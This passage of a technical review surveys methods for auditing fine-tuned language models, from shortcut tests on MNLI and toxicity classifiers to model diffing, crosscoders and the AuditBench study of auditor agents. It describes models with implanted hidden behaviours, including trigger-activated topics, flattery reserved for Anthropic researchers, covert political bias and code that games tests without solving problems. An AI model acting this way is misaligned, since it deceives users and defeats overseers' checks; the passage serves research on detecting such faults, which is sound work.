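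False alarms occur in text. Kamp and colleagues found word and position preferences in models with nothing to learn, and some of these preferences recurred across random seeds. When one class had no distinctive word in an experiment by Loncour and colleagues, the average explanation for that class gave more weight to the beginning and end of the sentence. Lee and colleagues argue that findings about a model's mechanisms must be reproducible before they count as evidence of a fault. This is a sensible minimum, but a biased explanation method can produce the same false alarm every time.

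Text has an advantage over images in that a person can read a token such as "7/10" and recognise it as a possible shortcut, whereas a heatmap of an X-ray may take a specialist to interpret. Written ratings and actors' names are probably comparable to the hospital tag, because they appear at specific places in the input. Word overlap, text length and writing style are more like the background blur, because they involve the whole input and no single token represents them. The poor results for blur therefore probably apply to them too.

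An auditor's list of suspected cues should therefore include cues that highlighted words can't show, such as overlap and length. The probe set also needs inputs that contain each cue, because explanations of ordinary inputs may not reveal the fault.

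## Testing a suspected shortcut by editing the input

Explanations and word statistics can lead an auditor to suspect that a model relies on a shortcut. To test this, the auditor removes the suspected feature from an input without changing the correct label, then measures how much the model's prediction changes. If the prediction depended on the feature, the model should become less confident in the label associated with that feature.

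### Measuring the shift

Let x be the original input, x′ the edited one, and y the label that goes with the feature in the training data. The shift is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

Suppose a model may be answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | p(contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum opens every day. | The museum is never open on Sundays. | 0.94 |
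| Edited | The museum opens every day. | The museum is closed on Sundays. | 0.71 |

Both hypotheses contradict the premise, so a model that understood the sentences would have little reason to change its answer. The shift is −0.23.

One pair proves little, because almost any rewording moves the probability somewhat. The auditor therefore edits many inputs and applies a paired t-test, which divides the mean shift by its standard error:

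t = mean(Δp) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the shifts and n is the number of pairs. Suppose five pairs give shifts of −0.23, −0.02, −0.11, +0.01 and −0.15. The mean is −0.10 and t is −2.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. Twenty pairs with the same mean and spread would give a t of −4.6 and a p-value of about 0.0002. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because each text is compared with itself and differences in topic or difficulty between texts drop out.

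Some explanation methods also edit inputs, but they search for any small change that flips the prediction. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a flip caused by a feature with no causal link to the class may point to a shortcut. This search can find a feature nobody suspected, as it did with the scores written in film reviews. Testing a suspected feature measures how much the model relies on it on average, even if no prediction flips.

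### Words that the task needs

Deleting a word is a fair test only if the word doesn't affect the correct label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" will both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it. The correlations alone don't reveal this difference, so Eisenstein argues that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are spurious.

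*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change that label to the one in question. A director's name scores low on both, so an auditor can swap names and expect the same prediction. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Deleting it from "The differential will not grow" changes the sentence's meaning, so a good model should change its answer. To test whether a model relies on the word "not", the auditor has to express the same meaning without it.

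Another approach is to collect examples that share the feature but have different labels, as the HANS challenge set does for word overlap. These examples also differ in other ways, which affects the result. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. On the pairs where "entailment" is wrong, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI, and RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS requires understanding passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI pairs of this kind. An auditor who wants to know how much a shortcut matters on everyday inputs should therefore edit those inputs.

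### How UNMASK selects and tests features

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the whole process. For MNLI it works as follows.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".
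2. Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, checks the code against the examples, and GPT-4o corrects it where necessary. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the original 625 patterns remain.
3. Fisher's exact test checks each pattern against each label on 70% of the pairs. Patterns that pass must pass again on the other 30%. A score based on odds ratio, coverage and precision then selects ten.
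4. A screen looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the model predicts the pattern's label more often there than on pairs without the pattern, the feature goes forward.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the feature. The code confirms that it has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
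6. A paired t-test measures the shift. The model counts as relying on the feature if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Testing 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests, so a p-value threshold of 0.05 would accept about 26 associations by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lowers the threshold, here to 0.004, so that only about 5% of the accepted associations should be false. The repeat on fresh pairs is a second safeguard against false associations.

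A full run costs about $10 in model fees. The authors repeated the first three steps with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which proposed nine of the ten features that GPT-4o had found.

### What the edits showed about BERT and RoBERTa

The table lists the ten MNLI features with BERT's shifts in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. "Absolutes" are words such as "all", "none" and "never".

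| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Negative absolute in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
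| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Conjunction in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
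| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

All ten features passed the screen for both models, so an auditor who stopped there would have concluded that RoBERTa relied on four features that the edits didn't confirm. The odds ratio was also a poor guide to which features the models used. The two features with the highest odds ratios had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, while plain negation, which had the lowest, affected both models.

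The nine confirmed features represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts. Three are versions of word overlap, five involve negations or absolutes, and one concerns length. When a pair contained several of the features, GPT-4o's edits were meant to remove them together. Replacing "never open" with "closed" in the museum example also removes two at once, though unintentionally, because it eliminates both the negation and the contrast between "every" and "never". Each shift is therefore an upper limit on what that one feature contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

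The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The published coverage and precision imply that the pattern occurred in about six of the 1,500 pairs in the repeat test, five of them contradictions. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the chance of at least five in six is

6 · (1/3)⁵ · (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.018

The edit test had only 27 pairs and gave a p-value of 0.11 for BERT. The mean shift was 0.32 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.28 for negation in the hypothesis, which passed easily with 421 pairs. About 70 pairs with the same mean and spread would have been enough to pass. The test therefore did not show that BERT relies on this pattern, but it does not rule that out.

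On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK selected ten features, and both models relied on all of them. Six contain words for religious, racial or other groups. In a stricter test on BERT that removed one feature at a time, all but interjections still passed. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest shift, 67 points. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so this feature is probably relevant to the task rather than a shortcut.

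### Why no sentiment word passed

UNMASK also selected ten features each for SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB features had enough examples to test. BERT did not count as relying on any of them. The average shifts were 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB, although the features' average odds ratios were about 5.

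Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because sentiment words correlate with the label by expressing what the task measures. That is a good reason not to call them spurious. But the edit test can't distinguish them from spurious words, because it shows only whether the prediction changed.

A simpler explanation is that the edits leave other negative language in place. Suppose a review calls a film "terrible", "boring" and "a waste of money". GPT-4o has to remove "terrible" but keep the review negative, so it can leave the other two. A model that relied heavily on all such words would still be almost certain that the review was negative, because it would be following something like an OR rule, where any one of them is enough.

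So the result doesn't support the paper's remark that these are correlations "models have learned to ignore". In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers removed all eight IMDB features at once using LEACE, which erases chosen features from a model's internal state. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, so it evidently uses information closely tied to those words. LEACE is imprecise, and it also lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, but a 20-point drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model ignores these correlations.

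An auditor could test whether "terrible" has too much influence by editing positive reviews that contain it, such as "I expected something terrible and loved every minute". Replacing the word with "different" should not change a good model's answer. Replacing it with "awful" would show nothing, because "awful" is also negative.

### When an edit changes more than the feature

A shift is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit did not change the correct label. One reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label (45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments). The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

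Even a 10% error rate could produce an average shift as large as several of those in the table. If one edit in ten changed the true label, and a perfect model lowered its probability from 0.95 to 0.05 each time, the average shift would be −9 points without any shortcut. Borderline changes should have a much smaller effect. RoBERTa received exactly the same edits, so its results can serve as a check. On the three features that only BERT relied on, RoBERTa's average shift stayed below 3 points in every training run. If the edits had often changed the label, RoBERTa should have responded too, since it is the more accurate model.

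This check doesn't help with word overlap, where the edits affected both models. The correct label for the edited pairs was entailment, and removing the overlap meant rewording the hypothesis. This makes the inference harder, because the model has to match different words that have the same meaning. Some of the 15-point drop may come from this added difficulty and not from the overlap rule. An auditor could estimate how much by rewording other pairs to the same extent while keeping the overlap. They could also remove the overlap from pairs where it is high and "entailment" is wrong. A model that relied on overlap should become more accurate on those pairs.

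Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. *VoirDire* (2026) warns that a rewrite may pass every check and still alter relevant content or add something new. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem while testing reward models, which score responses and help to train chat models. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel, even though the first letter shouldn't affect the score.

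Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changes the review to begin with a consonant and then changes it back, and the researchers compare the two rewrites:

effect = score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed)

In the example, neither rewrite has typos, so both score −5.6 and the effect is 0. Across the experiment, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the effect from the single rewrite moved further from zero as the typos increased. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

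Reber and colleagues also tried the method on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, so it isn't limited to reward models. It would suit an audit of negation, in which the auditor removes "never", restores it, and compares the two versions. It wouldn't fix the overlap problem, because a pair without overlap is harder whichever direction the rewriting goes.

### Repair as a further test

If the edits have revealed a real shortcut, training the model not to use it should raise accuracy on examples where the shortcut leads to wrong answers. UNMASK's true/false tests make this easy to try because they can sort the entire training set into examples with and without each feature.

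Ravuru and Srivastava compared several repair methods. Product of experts trains the main model together with a small one that is given only the suspicious features, so the main model gains little by learning what those features already predict. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the classification head, on data in which features and labels are balanced.

A weighted version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.41 to 64.99%, and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.48% on HANS and gained 4.08 points. BERT still misjudged many of the HANS pairs where overlap misleads. Its accuracy on them rose from between 1 and 10% to between 19 and 55%, depending on the type of overlap, and varied a great deal between training runs.

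On CivilComments, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of 16 groups formed from eight identities and the two labels. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the model's head, raised it from 58.97% to 71.84% for BERT, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with groups labelled by hand. The weighted product of experts reached 64.66%. On MNLI, the weighted product of experts did better than deep feature reweighting, which lowered BERT's score by 3.4 points and didn't improve robustness. The researchers suggest that the MNLI shortcuts are spread over three labels in ways that a new head can't undo, while mentions of identity are concentrated in toxic comments. A suspected feature may therefore be harmful even if an auditor tries one repair and sees no improvement.

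An improvement also doesn't prove that the auditor found the right feature. In one run, the researchers kept the same repair, product of experts, but replaced UNMASK's features with ten single words that correlated with the labels. HANS accuracy still reached 60.5%, compared with an average of 63.8% with UNMASK's features. Single words can't express overlap between two sentences, so much of the gain didn't depend on identifying that overlap.

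The held-out edits are a more direct check. After deep feature reweighting, BERT's shifts were 62% smaller on average. But the same repair left the model worse at MNLI and no better at HANS, so smaller shifts don't guarantee a better model. An auditor should report both the shifts and the accuracy on misleading examples.

An auditor who can't retrain the model can average its predictions over edited inputs. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of the input for each value of the shortcut and combine the results:

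f(x) = Σₛ wₛ · p(y | x edited to have value s)

The weights wₛ add up to 1. For a biography, one version would describe a man and the other a woman, so the person's original gender no longer affects the result. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys from paralegals, using data in which gender matched the occupation 95% of the time. They then reversed the link in the test data. In one training set-up, the average AUROC was 0.27 without the edits and 0.93 with them, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. The auditor must already know the shortcut and all its possible values to use this method.

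### Removing a trait that nobody has named

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to remove an unwanted trait without knowing what it is. Their main example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. They argue that the training examples share a malicious author's manner, which the model learns along with the coding task.

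GRASP is a three-step method that relies on the difference between a shared trait and a varied task. The trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the many parts of the task push them in different directions. If the trait's push is strong enough, it will dominate the overall change in the weights.

1. Fine-tune the model as usual with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.
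2. For each matrix of weight changes, find the top singular vectors u and v, which describe its single strongest direction.
3. Start again from the original model and remove that direction from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it had already learned along this direction but can't learn more along it. Under the paper's assumptions, the match between the recovered direction and the true one falls short of perfect by at most about 2m/(a√r), plus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here m is the strength of the task's average push, a is the strength of the trait's push, and r is the number of directions the task spreads over. If the trait's push is five times as strong as the task's average push and the task spreads over 100 directions, the shortfall is at most about 0.04, plus that error.

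| Training data | Measure of the trait | Trait, ordinary | Trait, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32 billion parameters) | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts (1.5 billion) | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

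In the first two rows, the task itself is harmful, so a high task score means the model still writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice when asked. The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers.

The results for insecure code are impressive, since GRASP also did better than two methods that use labelled examples of the trait. The political result is more modest. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 0.336 and scored 1.69 for financial content, and GRASP brought both figures only part of the way back to those levels.

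Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions, but many shortcuts would not meet them. For example, only some film reviews contain a written rating, and these ratings push the prediction towards "positive" in some reviews and "negative" in others. The strongest direction in that training run may well be sentiment itself, so an auditor would have to work out what the direction represents before removing it. They could do this by comparing the two fine-tuned models on edited inputs.

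### What attributions add to the search

UNMASK finds 172 candidate patterns in the training data and chooses ten to test with edits before it runs the adapted model. Its scoring formula ranked the contrast between "every" and "never" first, although this pattern occurs in 1% of contradictions and is the only one of the ten that neither model detectably used. Attributions from the adapted model could help to choose which of the other 162 to test, because a pattern whose words receive high attribution scores in many predictions is more worth testing than one that is merely common in the data.

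Attributions can also suggest features that someone reading the data would miss, including patterns the model learned in pre-training. Lists of tokens ranked by local mutual information can suggest possible shortcuts too, if the auditor allows for their bias towards frequent words. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an earlier method compared attributions across datasets, which fails when the datasets share the same cue. Editing the input does not require datasets with different cues.

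If "7/10" keeps appearing at the top of explanations, for example, the auditor can write a rule that detects any number followed by "/10". Running the rule on the training data shows how often high and low scores occur with each label. The auditor then deletes the score from a few hundred reviews whose verdict is clear without it, and measures how much the model's predictions shift. Explaining the edited reviews would show which words now support the prediction, which is useful when several cues can substitute for one another.

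Some shortcuts, such as Ravuru and Srivastava's examples of topic and style, can't be written as a true/false rule. On one part of RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected model responses, none of their 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests, and they couldn't tell whether the data had no surface cues or only cues that their code couldn't express. Influential training examples may help, because an auditor can notice that they share a tone without being able to define it. A language model can then rewrite inputs in a different tone, and then back into the original one. No rule can confirm that the tone has changed, so the auditor has to read a sample of the rewrites.

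## Auditing adapted models that generate text

When auditing a classifier, an auditor can pick one of its few labels and look for the words that support it. A chat model can write anything, so the auditor first has to find out how adaptation changed what the model writes. Tan and colleagues could trace Olmo-3's errors through training because a program had already marked which answers broke an instruction, but most faults in open-ended text have no such check.

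The fault may also be rare. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, an auditor who reads its answers to 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing the fault. They would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, they might not recognise the fault. For example, one test model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else, so each answer looks normal on its own.

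Model diffing narrows the search by comparing a model's internals or outputs before and after fine-tuning. It doesn't require the tuning data, but an auditor who has the data can start with it.

### Odd correlations in the tuning data

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) search training data for unexpected patterns. They feed each text through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder to record which of about 65,000 features are active anywhere in the text. Most features have a short description, so this produces a long list of properties for each text. This step does not involve the model being audited.

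They then look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations, one feature occurs in 500 prompts, another in 400 responses, and both in 300 conversations. The score is then log(0.03/0.002) / (−log 0.03) = 0.77. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers discard pairs whose descriptions have similar meanings.

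In a test, ten generated texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary texts. The method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that searched the same texts for correlations found the planted ones only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the tuning data of Tulu-3, a chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting format) in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the responses. The cause was maths answers that contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3's developers had told the model that generated these answers to include this sentence, but it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn to use it.

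So far this was only a correlation in the data. To find out what Tulu-3 had learned, the researchers compared maths prompts whose answers contained the sentence with those whose answers did not. They identified five possible triggers and wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu-3 tended to add the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also added the sentence to some coding answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat model from the same family, never used it.

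The sentence is harmless, but the case is a good model for an audit because it links a pattern in the data to a changed behaviour. The coding result also shows why auditors should test prompts unlike the ones where they found the pattern.

The method can only find patterns that the autoencoder has features for. About 4,000 features had no description, perhaps because the company that released the autoencoder had removed many harmful ones. If so, the method could miss some of the harmful behaviour it is meant to find.

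An auditor without the tuning data can compare the two models' answers in the same way. Jiang and colleagues compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-Next, which was fine-tuned from it and handles images as well as text. On 1,000 chat prompts, nonsensical fragments involving words like "everybody" or "nobody" were 8.6 percentage points more common in LLaVA-Next's answers. Such a comparison reveals a change only if the prompts happen to bring it out.

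### Activation differences on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace even on text that has nothing to do with the tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of general text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' internal states in the middle layer:

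δⱼ = average of (h_tuned − h_base) at position j

The result, δ, is a list of numbers, which the researchers turned into words in two ways. First, they inserted δ into the model at the end of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words, and recorded which words the model predicted next. Second, they used steering, which adds a scaled copy of δ to the model's internal state while it writes. When they asked a model tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks.

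The 33 models tested had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers had tuned them to treat false claims as true, give harmful advice, prefer cats, or play a game in which they hint at a secret word. Depending on the model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the tuning data.

The researchers then had an agent based on GPT-5 work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model, and another language model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5.

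| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and steered answers from δ | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Words and steered answers from δ | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little. For a model tuned on false claims about baking, the agent earned a 2 by naming cake baking as the subject, without identifying any of the false claims. The method is therefore much better at revealing the topic of the tuning data than what the model learned from it.

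Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the tuning examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they remove a trait that every training example shares.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the tuned model's internal state that lies along δ with the original model's:

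h′ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_tuned

where P keeps only the component along δ. If the trace is overfitting, this should make the model worse at predicting the tuning data and better at predicting other text. Both things happened for two of the three small models. For Gemma 3 1B, the loss rose on the tuning data but also rose slightly on other text, by about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions.

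A more varied training set should then weaken the trace, and it did when the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 tuning documents. Adding 4,000 web documents reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade was at most 2 in every setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding web text also weakened the false beliefs, so some of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. The other two models kept more of their false beliefs.

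### Differences in next-token scores

Minder and colleagues' method needs a strong, constant signal. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for weaker signals by comparing the two models' raw scores for every possible next token. For a token v after a text x,

Δ(v, x) = score_tuned(v, x) − score_base(v, x)

This can reveal changes that almost never show up in the model's output. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 and its raw score rises by 2, it becomes about seven times as likely, but the model will still generate it less than once in 1,000 attempts.

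With the suggested settings, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 general texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The auditor needs the full set of scores from both models, but not their internal states.

Kocher and colleagues compared this with the activation method on versions of Qwen3 1.7B tuned on false facts about baking. The tuning data ranged from baking documents alone to a mix with two ordinary documents for every baking document. At every ratio, the score differences produced more relevant tokens and helped an agent more. They tested only one subject and one small model, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

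They also examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 implanted false beliefs about reward models. One is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is unsuitable. "AI" was among the top tokens at 60.6% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. On multilingual text, they included words for colours, which match a belief about answers in Spanish.

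These are useful leads, but the researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. Without that list, an auditor who saw "chocolate" would have to guess that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong. The top 52 tokens also included "for", "in" and "to", each at more than 7% of positions, and broad words such as "math" and "Tech" that could match many different beliefs. A placebo run would show which tokens rise after any fine-tuning.

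The simple ranking puts everything the model has learned in one list. To separate subjects, Kocher and colleagues group tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model tuned on both baking and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the tuning documents, so the auditor has to separate the effects of formatting from those of content.

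### Features shared by two models

Individual words describe some changes only crudely, such as a greater tendency to refuse. Features from a sparse autoencoder can be more specific, but an autoencoder trained on the original model may not work well on the adapted one. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 MNLI examples. At a late layer, the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity of the autoencoder features was only 0.557. The gap may partly reflect real changes in what the model represents. It may also arise partly because the autoencoder had never processed the adapted model's states, and because many features switch on or off at a threshold, which can make a small shift look large.

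A crosscoder avoids this mismatch by learning one set of features for both models. It combines their internal states for the same text, x_base and x_tuned, into one list of feature activations z. It then rebuilds each state with a separate decoder:

z = the largest values of ½(E_base·x_base + E_tuned·x_tuned), with the rest set to 0

x_base ≈ D_base·z and x_tuned ≈ D_tuned·z

Each feature has a direction in each decoder. If dᵢ is the direction for feature i, the auditor can compare the lengths of the two:

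share(i) = ‖dᵢ,tuned‖ / (‖dᵢ,tuned‖ + ‖dᵢ,base‖)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the tuned model.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes because only a few features can be active at once. Features that both models use all the time do most to reduce the reconstruction error, so they take up the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences between the models and add a second error term:

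‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)·z_reserved‖²

Only the reserved features can reduce this error. The training text also includes each model's answers to the same kinds of prompts, so it contains more examples of what changed.

They tested the method on ten models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, using the same kinds of implanted behaviour as Minder and colleagues. For each model, they took the three features at the far end of the scale, read the texts that activated them most, and steered the model with them. They found a feature tied to the implanted behaviour in all ten models, compared with six using the best rival crosscoder.

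The models tuned on harmful advice had two such features. Strengthening one made harmful answers more common, while strengthening the other made the model refuse even harmless requests. Both had similar effects in the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning had made existing tendencies easier to trigger. The result was weaker for the model that prefers cats. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it made the model express affection for animals in general.

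The researchers also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the reserved features had shares within 0.01 of 0.5, as they should. This test is easy because identical models have identical internal states for the same text. Comparing the original model with one tuned on harmless data would show whether the method distinguishes important changes from trivial ones.

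### Models that describe their own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, skip the lists of words and features and train a model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. They start by making thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known change. They then train an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that every copy gives the right description when the adapter is attached:

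minimise the average over i of loss(answer yᵢ to question q from model Mᵢ with adapter A)

Here Mᵢ is a fine-tuned copy and yᵢ is the correct description of how it changed. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on copies not used in its training.

In the main experiment, each copy was trained to bring up one topic only after a particular code. One copy, for instance, worked basketball into its answers whenever a message began with the right digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100 by asking what topic they had been trained on. For Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.21 for the same question without the adapter and 1.38 for guesses based on the answers to 20 ordinary questions. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the adapter scored about 4.6.

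The researchers also trained a second adapter to summarise news. They tuned each copy of the model on 100 stories that expanded one headline, and the adapter had to recover that headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on new copies of Qwen3-4B. But each adapter did poorly on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, barely better than asking the model directly.

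This is a serious obstacle for an audit, because the auditor would have to know what kind of change to expect before training the adapter. The method also failed to recover the triggers. An adapter trained to report the code got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. An auditor might learn that a model has a hidden tendency to write about basketball without learning what triggers it. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour.

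### Whether the tools help an auditor

A tool can produce relevant evidence that an auditor fails to use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 implanted behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and questioning most versions rarely reveals the behaviour.

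The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
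| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening is fixed, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts left to the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, which use only the model's outputs. They worked much better when another language model generated a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it often wrote none. It never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

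Tools that examine the model's internal state gave mixed results. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder that showed features related to AI governance, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, but having the model write the user's messages did, because it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

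Some tools made the agent worse by distracting it from productive questions. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

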